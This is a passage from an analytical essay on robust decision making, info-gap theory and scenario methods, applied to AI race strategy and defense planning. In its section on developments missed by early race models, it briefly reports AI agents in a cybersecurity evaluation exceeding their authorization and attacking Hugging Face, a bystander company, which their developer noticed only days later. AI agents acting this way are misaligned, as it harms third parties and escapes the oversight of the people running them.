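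An ensemble may leave out a whole variable. The worked model assumes that a state that races and avoids a catastrophe keeps what it has built. In effect, every future in the original ensemble sets t, the probability that the rival steals the finished system, at zero. If theft is possible and the racing state then loses h, racing's expected loss rises from 0.3 to 0.3 + 0.7 × t × h. With t at 0.5 and h at 1, the loss is 0.65, and slowing is the better choice once r is above 0.35 instead of 0.7.

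The ensemble may also leave out a kind of actor or event, such as a third developer who continues after both rivals have slowed. No value of r can represent that developer's decision.

Running more futures does not reveal failures caused by something the model leaves out. If a strategy fails in 1 per cent of the futures an ensemble could contain, 300 runs drawn at random have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one failure. But if the strategy fails only when theft occurs, and the model does not include theft, even three million runs will contain no failures.

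### Inside model-land

Thompson and Smith (2019), in *Escape from model-land*, describe a state of mind in which people test simulations against other simulations and treat an outcome's frequency across runs as its real-world probability. They worry most about the "Big Surprise", an important event that the model cannot produce. Such an event makes the model's probabilities worthless rather than updating them, because they were conditional on the model being right.

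Thompson and Smith's example from economics is the type of model that many central banks used before the 2007–2008 financial crisis. These models had no financial sector, which may well have ruled out a banking collapse in every run. Thompson and Smith call this omission a "Known Neglected" because economists knew about it. They add that adding the missing mechanism after each shock is not a reliable way to predict the next one.

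They see two ways out of model-land. Weather forecasters can compare thousands of forecasts with what happened and learn when to distrust their model. For questions that come up only once, such as the temperature in 2100, somebody has to judge how far the model falls short and say so. The IPCC did this in 2013, when its experts judged that actual warming by 2100 had only about a two-in-three chance of falling inside the climate models' central 90 per cent range. That raised the chance of an outcome outside the range from 10 to about 33 per cent.

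AI races are clearly among the questions that come up only once. But a probability of surprise is less useful for choosing between strategies than for correcting a forecast. In the original worked model, slowing has an average loss of 0.25 and racing one of 0.30. A surprise that made slowing catastrophic and spared racing would reverse that order even at a probability of 5 per cent. A surprise that did the opposite would strengthen the case for slowing. Someone who admits to a 5 per cent chance of a Big Surprise is being honest about the model, but still doesn't know which strategy that chance favours.

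Part of the critique doesn't apply to exploratory modeling, whose advocates also refuse to treat the number of runs that reach an outcome as a measure of its probability. But the objection about missing mechanisms still holds, because a thousand versions of a model without banks will never produce a bank run.

### Does the objection to info-gap theory reach RDM?

Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, has spent years attacking a rival method, info-gap decision theory, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed. An info-gap analyst starts from a best estimate of the uncertain quantities and draws ever larger regions around it. The robustness of a strategy is the size of the largest region in which it always meets some required standard:

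α(q, û) = the largest α for which R(q, u) ≤ R_c for every u in U(α, û)

Here q is the strategy, û the estimate, U(α, û) the region of size α around it, R the loss and R_c the largest acceptable loss. Suppose a state's best guesses in the worked model are r = 0.8 and h = 0.4, and it will accept an expected loss of up to 0.25. Slowing meets that standard as long as neither guess is off by more than 0.21. Racing never meets it, so slowing ranks higher under info-gap theory. Slowing's score would still be 0.21 if it brought certain catastrophe whenever r fell below 0.5, because the search stops before r gets that low.

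Sniedovich (2009), in *A Guided Tour of Info-Gap's Robustness Analysis*, uses the term "No Man's Land" for the area that info-gap analysis leaves unexamined. In one of his examples, the uncertain quantity lies between −7 and 7 and the estimate is 3. One decision meets the standard almost everywhere and another fails over large parts of the range, yet info-gap theory ranks the second higher because it does better near 3. Extending the possible values to the whole number line does not change the analysis.

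He argues that the theory's users call the estimate poor, perhaps a wild guess, and don't claim that the truth is more likely to be near it than far from it, so they have no reason to search only nearby. In the peer-reviewed note *Fooled by Local Robustness* (2012), he concludes that the measure is "utterly unsuitable" under those conditions. He also argues that info-gap theory is an instance of Wald's worst-case rule, applied to a neighborhood of the estimate instead of the whole space.

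The objection seems right where the estimate is a wild guess. A user can avoid it by assuming that values become less likely as they get farther from the estimate. Sniedovich (2011), in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*, notes that Hall and Harvey did this in a 2009 study of flood risk. But that assumption is a prior, and the theory was supposed to work without one.

RDM largely escapes this criticism because its analysts sample the whole space they have chosen instead of starting from a best estimate. Sniedovich's review of a climate policy study that compared RDM with info-gap theory supports this reading. In that study, Hall, Lempert and colleagues tested four emission strategies against 2,662 futures and found that the two methods led to similar but not identical advice. Sniedovich criticized only the info-gap half, and complained that with so few futures the team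 could have checked every strategy in all of them. McPhail and colleagues left info-gap measures out of their 2018 comparison because those measures start from a best estimate, as Sniedovich (2022) notes in *Review 1-2022*.

However, Sniedovich's remedy covers only the space under study. He assumes that the true value lies somewhere in that space and asks analysts to search all of it. An RDM study of r and h does this and still does not consider theft. The region it leaves unexplored, its No Man's Land, begins at the edge of the ensemble, farther out than in info-gap theory.

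### Two early race models and what came after

Anyone can test the critique on AI races by checking whether models from before 2023 could represent later developments. Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model includes the number of teams, a skill ceiling, enmity, each team's capability and safety level, and what the teams know. Han and colleagues' 2019 model includes repeated choices between safety and speed, a prize for finishing, and a chance of disaster.

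Four developments offer a reasonable test of whether an ensemble can cover what nobody thought to include. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. HotHardware reported in August 2026 that the chipmaker Nvidia's sales forecast assumed no data-center revenue from China, though the controls may not be the only reason.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, now trail the leading closed models by a moderate distance. SiliconANGLE reported in September 2026 that Xiaomi gave its newest open-weight model a score of 46.3 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index, where the leading closed model scored 58.

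Companies have also halted work on their own models. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved a new model after internal safety tests.

Finally, AI agents have acted beyond their authorization. METR reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

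| Development | Armstrong and colleagues (2013) | Han and colleagues (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Effect only, as a wider gap in capability | No place |
| Open-weight models close behind | No place, since only the winner's AI ever runs | No place, since developers copy conduct and not systems |
| A company halts training or shelves a release | Roughly, as a high safety level fixed in advance | Partly, as a switch to the careful option |
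| Agents exceed their authorization | Only as a disaster after the race is won | Only as a disaster for the careless developer |

Neither model could fully express any of the four, and the nearest fits are misleading. In the Armstrong model with public knowledge and full enmity, controls that widened the leader's advantage from 0.2 to 0.4 would cut the chance of disaster from 80 to 60 per cent. This makes the controls look purely beneficial, though their target may resent them. If they also doubled enmity from 0.5 to 1, the chance of disaster would stay at 60 per cent. An analyst can vary the advantage and the enmity separately, but the model does not link them.

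The Hugging Face attack fits the two models worst. It took place during testing, before anyone had won the race, and the victim was a bystander. In both models, the only actors are developers, and a system can do harm only by failing.

This is a harsh test, because omissions are easy to list in hindsight and neither model was meant as an inventory of AI policy. It also doesn't show that the four developments were unimaginable, since people were discussing chip controls and disobedient AI systems well before 2023. The modelers left these out to keep the mathematics manageable. Most of the gaps are therefore closer to Thompson and Smith's "Known Neglecteds" than to unknown unknowns. That is fairly good news for exploratory modeling, because a team can find neglected variables by asking more people.

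### Looking for what a plan takes for granted

The founders of RDM, Lempert, Popper and Bankes, took up the problem early, in *Confronting Surprise* (2002). They argued that planners who rely on a single forecast make themselves easier to surprise, because they stop paying attention to whatever doesn't fit it. They thought large ensembles would expose a strategy's weaknesses to several kinds of surprise. This is a convincing argument for ensembles over single forecasts, but it leaves open how a new kind of surprise gets into the ensemble.

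In *Robust policy analysis for complex open systems*, Bankes proposes a contest between a set of strategies and a set of challenges. When a strategy survives every challenge so far, analysts look for harder challenges by running search algorithms, scanning new data and asking people to imagine plausible ways to make it fail. If the contest reveals a new dimension of uncertainty, they add it to the program that generates futures. When no strategy survives, they build better ones.

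The search algorithms in this scheme can find harmful combinations of existing factors, but a new factor has to come from data or from a person. For example, an algorithm searching over r and h will never add theft to the model. Bankes's approach gives people a regular occasion to ask what the model leaves out, and a reason to keep asking after the results look good. He concedes that nobody can guarantee a strategy against every surprise.

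RAND has a method for finding the assumptions behind a plan, which Dewar sets out in five steps in *Assumption-Based Planning*. Planners first list the assumptions, then pick out those that are both "load-bearing", meaning that the plan would fail without them, and vulnerable to some plausible event. For each of these, they define signposts that would warn of its failure, shaping actions that might keep it true, and hedging actions in case it fails anyway. RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) page explains that unwelcome surprises often come from assumptions that leaders had forgotten they were making. Lempert's *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (2019) describes the method as one of the ingredients of RDM.

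The plan to slow down under an inspection agreement, for example, depends on the assumptions that inspectors can find the rival's computers, that the rival's government controls its own companies, and that nobody outside the agreement is close behind. A planner could write down the last assumption without having foreseen open-weight models. The method's strength is that asking what must be true for a plan to work is usually easier than imagining everything that might happen. A sudden improvement in freely available models would be a signpost, an offer to bring other developers into the agreement would be a shaping action, and keeping some computing capacity in reserve would be a hedge.

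The book's subtitle gives the aim as reducing "avoidable surprises", which is about right, because the exercise can miss an assumption that all its participants share. A group of race modelers, for instance, might never list the assumption that precautions slow development.

### Will anyone see it in time?

An adaptive strategy seems to need less foresight. Bankes describes plans with signposts that trigger a switch from one course to another, so the planners needn't know which future will arrive. But they do need to recognize it early enough for the switch to help.

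The worked model shows how much this matters. Suppose the state slows but watches the rival, and with probability d it detects a continuing race early enough to join in. Starting late is more dangerous than starting at once, so give it a loss of 0.4 instead of 0.3. If the state detects nothing in time, it loses h as before. The expected loss is

(1 − r) × (0.4d + (1 − d)h)

With r at 0.5 and h at 1, the adaptive strategy loses 0.5 if the signpost never works and 0.2 if it always does. Racing loses 0.3, so the adaptive strategy is better only if the state detects the race in time more than two-thirds of the time. Assuming perfect detection would make adaptation look far safer than it is.

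The Hugging Face attack gives some idea of how quickly real signposts work. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and the company did not find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack four days earlier. OpenAI was monitoring its own systems, which should be easier than monitoring a secretive rival. It then tightened its controls and paused some training, so adaptation did work after a surprise that everyone survived, but a signpost that takes ten days would be useless in a catastrophe that unfolds in three.

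Signposts also usually warn of something specific, while Thompson and Smith suggest a more general alarm. In their forecasting systems, a "purple light" comes on when the model enters conditions it has never explored or produces abnormal output. The light means that users shouldn't interpret the forecast in the usual way. Race analysts could do the same by agreeing in advance which observations would mean that their ensemble no longer applied, for example a serious incident that fits none of their futures. They would still have to work out what to do next, but the alarm could stop them from trusting old results.

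### What players bring to the table

A tabletop game can introduce variables that an equation writer left out, because players look for moves that help them, whether or not those moves are easy to model. Gruetzemacher and colleagues listed twelve recurring storylines from the Intelligence Rising games. Stealing a rival's model or its algorithmic secrets was among the most common moves. Players also fought over Taiwan, cheated on agreements to slow down, and disrupted the chip supply, which slowed progress without stopping it. In many games the losing bloc used military force to keep the winner from deploying its system.

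The two early race models include almost none of this. In the Armstrong model, a team that is behind can respond only by cutting its own safety, not by stealing from the leader or bombing it. An analyst who had watched a few games would have had good reason to add theft to the worked model.

The games did less well on the other developments in the trial. Chip disruption is one of the twelve storylines, and the facilitators mention open-sourcing advanced technology among the ways an actor can increase risk. But they report that companies often talked about safety to governments while neglecting it internally, and that restraint usually came only when a government imposed it, which gives little warning that a company might shelve its own model. None of the storylines is about AI agents exceeding their authorization.

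Games can also miss variables. Intelligence Rising began in 2018 as a free-form exercise, but its designers gave it a fixed structure in 2019, and all 43 sessions in the study came after that change. The structure makes sessions easier to compare, but it probably also makes it harder for players to do something the designers didn't expect. Three senior facilitators supplied the reflections, so a storyline that none of them found striking could have gone unrecorded. A looser game with unfamiliar players might reveal more omitted variables than another dozen sessions of the same game.

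Running the games made the facilitators less confident about any particular future. They came to think that policymakers need proposals that can cope with a wide range of events and discontinuities, which is close to what RDM's advocates want. The games and the models can also be used to correct each other, since players suggest what to include and modelers can test whether including it would change the choice.

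### Surprises with familiar effects

An ensemble can protect against an event that nobody imagined if the event acts through a variable that somebody included. A coup, a lost election and a government's failure to control its companies are different events, but in the worked model each could make the rival less likely to slow. A strategy that does acceptably when r is 0.1 can cope with any of them insofar as it lowers r to 0.1, even if the analyst was thinking only of spies. This is the best argument for using wide ranges that include extreme values even when nobody can say what would cause them, since a cause may emerge later.

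The protection ends when a surprise changes how actions lead to results. Suppose a third developer, working from published AI models, carries on whenever both rivals slow, and this gives the state an expected loss of 0.4 where it used to lose nothing. Slowing then has an expected loss of 0.4r + (1 − r)h. In the original model, an official who puts r at 0.8 should slow, however bad the rival's victory would be. With the third developer included, slowing has an expected loss of at least 0.32, compared with 0.3 for racing, so the same official should race, again however bad the rival's victory would be. Testing every value of r and h in the original model would have made the official more confident that slowing was right.

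## Do thousands of runs help decision-makers or overwhelm them?

Filling the gaps described in the last section makes the ensemble much larger. Ten values each for r, h, the provocation effect k and the chance of theft t make 10,000 futures. Testing three strategies in each future produces 30,000 results. The analyst can score these results on at least four measures, but may have only an hour to brief the minister on them.

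Critics say that output on this scale defeats its own purpose because people can't compare thousands of futures, several measures and several conflicting aims at once, so they either ignore the study or rely on somebody's summary of it. Moallemi, Kwakkel and colleagues (2020) explain in *Exploratory modeling for analyzing coupled human-natural systems under uncertainty* that analysts who test only a few strategies picked in advance can miss important trade-offs. Many teams therefore use optimization algorithms to search for strategies, but these often return a whole set of options, each better than the others at something, which gives people even more to compare.

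Another complaint is that such a study recommends nothing. In the worked model, the inspection agreement has a lower average loss than racing but a higher worst-case loss, and more runs won't settle which to choose. RDM's developers intend this because they want people to rank the options themselves, in a discussion informed by the computer's results. A minister who asked for advice may still be disappointed.

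If the minister relies on a summary, much of the power to decide passes to whoever writes it. From the same runs, one honest official could report that slowing beats racing in two-thirds of futures, while another could report that slowing's worst loss is more than three times racing's. Fisheries scientists also use large simulations to compare management strategies, and Punt (2014) writes that the success of this work depends partly on how well people summarize and present the results.

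### What a short description leaves out

Scenario discovery is the main way robust decision making (RDM) handles the volume of output. In *A New Analytic Method for Finding Policy-Relevant Scenarios*, Groves and Lempert (2007) statistically analyzed many model runs of California's water system to find the few scenarios that mattered most to the choice. The method gives decision-makers a short rule describing when a policy fails. Ideally, the rule has high coverage (it captures most of the failures), high density (most of what it captures are failures), and few enough conditions to remember.

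Suppose an analyst spreads 1,000 futures evenly over r and h in the original worked model. Slowing does worse than racing in about 339 of them, and the analyst could describe those failures in several ways:

| Slowing fails when | Futures captured | Failures among them | Failures missed | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r is below 0.5 | 500 | 292 | 47 | 86% | 58% |
| r is below 0.5 and h is above 0.5 | 250 | 245 | 94 | 72% | 98% |
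| Either of those two limits holds with h above 0.5, or r is below 0.3 and h is 0.4 to 0.5, or r is 0.5 to 0.6 and h is above 0.7 | 310 | 304 | 35 | 90% | 98% |
| h exceeds r by more than 0.2 | 320 | 305 | 34 | 90% | 95% |

The third row's wording is imprecise. Its 310 futures are exactly those in any of three boxes: r below 0.5 and h above 0.5, r below 0.3 and h from 0.4 to 0.5, or r from 0.5 to 0.6 and h above 0.7.

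Using r alone gives 208 false alarms. Adding a limit on h removes nearly all of them but misses 94 failures. The three boxes catch most of those failures, but describing them takes eight limits, which few ministers would remember. Comparing h with r works almost as well and needs only one limit, but it requires subtracting a probability from an amount of harm.

Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, tested how people react to rules that combine inputs in this way. In two experiments, people liked the gains in accuracy and simplicity mainly when the combined inputs were conceptually similar. Two kinds of construction cost are presumably similar enough, but a rival's willingness to reciprocate and the harm from its victory probably are not.

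Coverage also counts every failure equally, however bad it is. The 94 failures that the two-limit rule misses are fairly mild, since the loss from slowing exceeds the loss from racing by at most 0.2. Inside the box, the difference reaches 0.7. In another model, a rule with the same coverage could miss the worst failures.

A high coverage figure means little without the density, the share of the selected futures that are failures. The Inland Empire Utilities Agency supplies water to about 800,000 people in southern California. In *Long-Term Water Management Under Climate Uncertainty*, Lempert (2008) describes how RAND tested the agency's long-term plan in 200 futures and found that it cost more than $3.75 billion in 120 of them. Conditions on three factors captured about 84 of these high-cost futures, a coverage of 70 per cent. But picking 70 per cent of all the futures at random would also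 capture about 70 per cent of the high-cost ones. The density could be anywhere from 51 to 100 per cent, depending on how many cheaper futures met the same conditions. The count of 120 also depends on the cost threshold the analysts chose for failure.

### Forecasts and scenarios for a fishery

Defenders of exploratory modeling reply that a single forecast is easy to absorb because it hides the analyst's choices. If a minister hears only that slowing has an expected loss of 0.25 and racing has one of 0.30, the decision is simple because the analyst has already decided how to weight the possible futures and whether to care about the worst case.

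In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) compared scenarios and forecasts as ways of presenting uncertainty. Participants used a computer dashboard that emphasized one or the other to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery, balancing economic and environmental aims. Andrew Parker, one of the experimenters, gave more detail in a talk reported in Maven's Notebook's *Considering the Role of Individual Cognition When Using Scenarios* (2023). The team assigned participants to the displays at random. Of 79 possible combinations of policies, 18 had a relatively high expected value, and the team had designed five of those 18 to do well over a wide range of futures.

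Both groups explored the options in similar ways and were equally likely to find a strategy with high expected value. But the scenario group chose robust strategies significantly more often, apparently because they paid more attention to the worst futures. A random choice among the 18 strategies would be robust 28 per cent of the time.

The result counts against the claim that showing people many futures paralyzes them, at least when the display is well designed. It also gives the defenders some support, because the forecast group was more likely to report picturing a single future and planning for it, even though only their display gave concrete likelihoods. People may therefore narrow the possibilities themselves when an analyst hasn't done it for them. However, both tools in the experiment were interactive and let people explore, so it didn't compare an exploratory study with the single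 number that defenders complain about.

Whether the scenario group decided better is also debatable. Someone who trusted the likelihoods and cared only about expected value would have no particular reason to prefer the five robust strategies. The experiment shows that a scenario display leads people toward the kind of strategy RDM's advocates value. In the original worked model, the same attention to bad futures would favor racing, because slowing has the larger worst-case loss. An official who designs a display can therefore influence the choice without changing the results.

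Leaving out uncertainty can also do harm. Jody Wong, who spoke alongside Parker, gave the example of the British government's 2002 dossier on Iraqi weapons. A later investigation found that its writers had removed the intelligence's expressions of uncertainty or had not made them clear enough. The dossier's central claims were false, and it helped justify a war. One case can't show how often this happens, but it shows why ease of understanding is a poor test of a document's value.

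### Useful but hard to explain

The Inland Empire study is unusual because RAND also surveyed the people who received the analysis. RAND held four workshops for the agency's managers and technical staff, local elected officials and community members. Groves, Knopman and colleagues (2008) documented the early workshops in *Presenting Uncertainty About Climate Change to Water-Resource Managers*, partly so that researchers could improve the approach. The first three workshops compared traditional scenarios, probabilistic forecasts and RDM with scenario discovery.

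The traditional scenarios were simple. Analysts chose two driving forces in advance, the climate and whether the agency met its goals, and combined them into four cases. In a hotter, drier climate, shortages occurred in 42 per cent of years if the agency missed its goals and 19 per cent if it met them. There were none in a slightly warmer and wetter climate. With scenario discovery, the important factors came out of the 200 runs, so participants had to follow a statistical argument as well. Lempert summarizes their ratings as follows:

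| Statement | Traditional scenarios | Scenario discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Provides results that can be used in planning | Agree somewhat | Agree strongly |
| Provides information on how to improve the plan | Agree somewhat | Agree somewhat |
| Is easy to explain to decision-makers | Agree somewhat | Disagree strongly |

Parker and colleagues heard something similar from the experts they interviewed, who found traditional scenarios easier to understand and most useful for deciding what a study should cover. The experts thought the scenarios derived from simulations contained more relevant information and were more useful for understanding trade-offs and choosing between options. This pattern supports both sides, because the people who used the output found it valuable but doubted that they could communicate it to others, which is where the critics expect the method to fail.

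The fourth workshop compared different ways of presenting RDM. Participants preferred scatter plots, which show each future as a point, to histograms. Afterwards, 35 per cent said the consequences of bad climate change seemed more serious than before, 40 per cent thought bad outcomes for the agency were more likely, and 75 per cent had become more confident in the planners' ability to manage the effects.

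Lempert takes these shifts as a sign that the analysis worked, though he adds that it needed to be easier for policymakers to understand. The shift in perceived likelihood is somewhat suspect because participants may have mistaken the share of bad runs for a probability. They may instead have learned something real about the climate, and we can't tell which from the percentages.

Parker warned in his talk that a vivid scenario can seem more likely than it is, especially when it combines several details. A hot, urbanized future can feel more likely than a hot one, although it can't be. Readers can make the same mistake with scenario discovery because its boxes combine conditions. If r and h are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and vary independently, there is a 50 per cent chance that r is below 0.5, but only a 25 per cent chance that r is below 0.5 and h is above 0.5. The second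 description may still sound more probable because it makes a better story about a dangerous and uncooperative rival.

### Understanding, satisfaction and better decisions

These studies measure different outcomes, and success on one doesn't guarantee success on another. People can like a result they have misread, or understand it and still dislike it or make a poor choice.

Researchers have studied satisfaction the most. Participants in the experiments on combined inputs said which descriptions they preferred, and those in the interviews and workshops said what they found useful. Such opinions matter because officials won't use a tool they dislike, but they are weak evidence of comprehension, particularly when the same people say the tool is hard to explain.

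The workshop surveys also covered participants' understanding of the concepts, but Lempert presents only ratings and reported changes of opinion. A stricter test would have right and wrong answers. Researchers could tell officials that slowing fails when r is below 0.5 and h is above 0.5, with a coverage of 72 per cent, and ask whether slowing is safe when r is 0.55 and h is 1. Someone who understood coverage would know that failures also occur outside that region, so the rule can't settle the question. Slowing does fail at that point, with a loss of 0.45 against 0.30 for racing. None of the findings above comes from such a test, although it would be cheap to run.

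The fishery experiment comes closest to measuring whether decisions improved, because the researchers controlled the model and could score every choice. Decisions outside a laboratory are harder to judge, since only one future happens and a sensible choice can turn out badly. Even in the laboratory, the result depends on how a better choice is defined. The scenario group did better on robustness and equally well on expected value.

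Research on traditional scenario planning offers a little more evidence. Phadnis (2017) found only three earlier experiments on whether it influences managers' judgment, all with students. Two had tested its effect on confidence and reached opposite conclusions. In three field studies with experts, using several scenarios did not consistently raise or lower confidence, but it did increase the preference for flexible investments. Flexibility is often valuable when the future is unclear, but it usually costs something, so preferring it isn't always an improvement.

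Derbyshire (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, tested a version of scenario planning designed to make people think about extreme outcomes. In a controlled experiment, it prompted them to consider surprising extremes. This is relevant to the last section's worry about omitted possibilities, but decision-makers need to do more than think of surprises to choose well.

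Parker described the psychological effects of scenarios as largely under-studied, because few people make decisions of this kind, their time is expensive, and their work is hard to reproduce in an experiment. There is therefore least evidence about the people the methods are supposed to help. The evidence gives no good reason to think a well-summarized ensemble overwhelms its users, and only limited reason to think it improves their decisions.

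### What the analysis costs

Computing is often the smaller part of the effort. RAND compared nine strategies for the Inland Empire agency over 200 futures, or 1,800 combinations. If each run took a minute, one processor would finish in 30 hours. If each took an hour, it would need 75 days, though many processors could share the runs. The amount of computing grows quickly when an optimization algorithm has to test thousands of strategies in each of thousands of futures.

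Building the model usually takes scarcer resources than running it. Analysts have to turn what officials and other participants know into equations, then check that those people recognize the result. RDM's developers concede that the cost of building models puts the method out of reach for many decision-makers. *Addressing Climate Change in Local Water Agency Plans* (Groves, Bloom and colleagues, 2013) demonstrated a simplified form of RDM in California's Sierra foothills, so cheaper versions are possible. An AI race study might take less work than a water study in one respect, because the published race models are small. But it would need time from security officials and AI developers, who are busy and may not want to reveal what they know.

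Language models could reduce the work. Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) designed a procedure in which a language model takes a plain description of a problem, identifies the parts of a model, looks for other perspectives and writes the program, while people check and correct the output at each step. The researchers tried it with ChatGPT 5.2 Instant on two hypothetical problems, the Lake Problem and a wind-power producer bidding in an electricity market, and got acceptable programs after a few rounds of correction.

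The Lake Problem is an easy test, because a standard program for it is publicly available and the language model may have seen it in training. Pei and colleagues chose the electricity problem partly because earlier studies had programmed it in different ways. Two successes after human correction don't establish an error rate or show how often a busy team would miss a mistake. Pei and colleagues also describe an experiment by Ali and colleagues in which 76 students built conceptual models with a language model's help. The students found the help fast and creative, but reported problems with accuracy, reliability and continuity. Newer language models may well make fewer mistakes, but people still have to find the remaining ones.

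Summary scores may not reveal coding errors. Suppose a language model confuses r, the chance that the rival reciprocates, with the chance that it doesn't, and writes the loss from slowing as r × h instead of (1 − r)h. If r and h are spread evenly and independently from 0 to 1, all four measures stay exactly the same, even though the program now favors slowing against the least cooperative rivals. An analyst who ran scenario discovery would have a good chance of noticing the error, because slowing would appear to fail when the rival was most likely to reciprocate.

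## What has become of these methods in defense planning?

If any officials were to use exploratory modeling routinely, one would expect them to be at the Pentagon. The American military paid for much of the early work and has had longer than almost anyone to decide whether the methods are worth the effort. It also plans against rivals who react, and its leaders have said since 2001 that they want forces able to cope with many possible wars.

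### From combat models to scenario space

The Army sponsored Bankes's 1992 note as part of a project on how much intelligence and electronic warfare contribute to winning battles. Critics at the time called the use of large computer models "bad science" and even "fraudulent", and Bankes accepted many of their complaints. Some programs had grown so large that outside experts had to trust a "priesthood" of insiders to explain them. Modelers also tended to simulate in detail whatever they knew how to simulate and ignore the rest, which biased the results.

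He illustrated these problems with a fictional story. The Joint Chiefs of Staff want a better way to choose weapons, so they commission a combat simulation that includes everything that might matter. It grows to several million lines of code and needs hundreds of thousands of inputs, so analysts can run only a few cases. The graphics impress the sponsors, and the managers are promoted. Then people whose weapons score badly question the assumptions, the program becomes too big to revise, and the military abandons it and starts building a successor.

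Paul Davis, who came to RAND after working in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, approached the problem through war planning. In *Exploratory Analysis*, he traces RAND's work on the method to the RAND Strategy Assessment System, a simulation that analysts used in the 1980s to study conventional and nuclear war. He adds that the original technology wasn't powerful enough for the exploration that later became feasible.

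Davis wanted to replace what he called point scenarios, each of which describes one war in detail, with fixed enemies, forces and warning times. In a typical example from the 1990s, Iraq invades Kuwait, and North Korea invades the South while American forces are busy in the Gulf. Adding more wars doesn't solve the problem, because each could still happen in many ways. Davis therefore treated each war as a space of possibilities and varied the strategies, forces, weapons, weather and even the equations used to model combat.

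Davis (2005), in *Introduction to Multiresolution, Multiperspective Modeling (MRMPM) and Exploratory Analysis*, gives an illustrative plan for exploring an invasion:

| Factor | Values | Number of values |
|---|---|---|
| Start of American deployment | 10 or 5 days before the invasion, the same day, or 5 days after | 4 |
| Invading divisions | 3, 6 or 12 | 3 |
| Allied brigades | 0, 3 or 6 | 3 |
| Lines of attack | 1 or 3 | 2 |
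| Spacing of the invading force | 50 or 100 meters | 2 |
| Invader's air defenses | Advanced or not | 2 |
| American long-range weapons | Advanced or not | 2 |
| Terrain | Open or mixed | 2 |
| Effect of air attacks in slowing the advance | Small or large | 2 |

Multiplying the numbers in the last column gives 2,304 cases, which Davis rounds to about 2,500. Even this plan fixes some important assumptions, since every case has very cloudy weather, short warning and no American forces in place beforehand. The design therefore concentrates on difficult wars, which is a sensible way to look for weaknesses.

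Davis preferred simple models with roughly three to twelve inputs, to keep the number of runs manageable. He warned that good simple models also take time and money, giving the example of half a million dollars for a simple model compared with five million for a detailed one.

Exploration changed what RAND's analysts focused on. In the standard scenarios, the United States made good use of warning and had effective allies. It already did well under those conditions, so studies based on them largely examined small additions to its strength. According to Davis, exploring variations drew attention to "Achilles' heel problems" and to enemies who might avoid a conventional fight. In the Persian Gulf, for example, chemical attacks on stored equipment could delay American forces, or local allies could collapse before those forces arrived. Some remedies were fairly obvious, such as protecting the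 stored equipment and exercising more often with the Gulf states.

These weaknesses matter more in war than in a study of rainfall, because an enemy looks for them. Suppose the defense in the table failed only when 12 divisions attacked along three lines and American deployment began five days late. That combination occurs in 96 cases, or 4 per cent. But an invader with 12 divisions could choose to attack along three lines and would try hard to achieve surprise. Davis warned that the appeal of probabilities can be "insidious, especially in war", partly because the factors are often correlated. A rival in an AI race may also learn which conditions a strategy handles badly and try to bring them about.

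Davis writes that the Pentagon's 1997 Quadrennial Defense Review, a periodic review of strategy and forces, applied a number of these ideas and methods. That suggests some influence on high-level planning, though he doesn't connect the methods to a particular purchase.

### Two studies of what to buy

Bennett, Bankes and Brooks (1997) applied exploratory analysis to choosing a mix of weapons. They argued that traditional analysis may not reveal the range of acceptable answers, and that improving the model or the data may not fix this.

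An invented example shows what they mean. A precision bomb costs 4 units and destroys 0.8 targets on average, while a simple bomb costs 1 unit and destroys 0.19. With a budget of 1,000 units, the military could buy 250 precision bombs and destroy 200 targets, or 1,000 simple bombs and destroy 190. A program that maximizes the number of targets destroyed would select only precision bombs. If the estimate for simple bombs rose from 0.19 to 0.21, it would select only simple ones. Yet with the first estimate, every possible mix comes within 5 per cent of the best result. A commander who knew this could choose a mixture, in case bad weather or jamming disabled one kind of bomb.

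Bennett and colleagues say that exploration gives decision-makers more flexibility, finds choices that hold up across different wars, and helps people understand the model. They don't mention any change in what the military bought in their abstract.

Nearly two decades later, Lempert, Warren and colleagues (2016), in *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty*, applied RDM to the mix of air-delivered munitions. They warned that existing planning processes might be vulnerable to "predictive failure", meaning that a force built for the predicted wars could be wrong for the ones that occur.

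RAND calls the study a "proof-of-concept demonstration" and says it suggests that RDM could help defense planners. That is a modest claim, given that RAND had been developing the method for more than a decade and that Bennett and colleagues had studied a very similar problem in 1997. A demonstration can show that analysts can do this kind of study, but showing that it improves decisions would require comparing the stockpile that planners chose with the one they would otherwise have bought.

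### The 2001 policy and the process that undercut it

In 2001, the Pentagon officially adopted much of what RAND's analysts had been asking for. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld introduced capabilities-based planning, which means building forces that can do well in a wide range of situations instead of preparing for a few specific wars. Its aims of flexibility, adaptiveness and robustness were close to those of exploratory modeling, but the policy didn't require any particular method. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the Pentagon's 2001 strategy review. GAO's *Quadrennial Defense Review* (2002) found both strengths and weaknesses and said that future reviews could benefit from better analysis.

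Rumsfeld also had the more practical problem of weighing the services' competing proposals. During the 1990s, the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps had each used their own assumptions to work out what forces they needed, and the results tended to favor what each service already wanted. GAO's *Defense Strategy* (2019) reports that officials recalled senior leaders having trouble getting beyond arguments over these assumptions. The secretary had no common basis for comparing, say, a Navy proposal for ships with an Air Force proposal for fighters.

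In 2002 the Pentagon set up a process, later called Support for Strategic Analysis (SSA), to give the services a common starting point for analysis. The policy office described a possible war, the Joint Staff wrote a plan for fighting it, and the office now called Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation (CAPE) listed the units needed in enough detail to feed large simulations of the whole campaign. The services were supposed to explore variations on that starting point.

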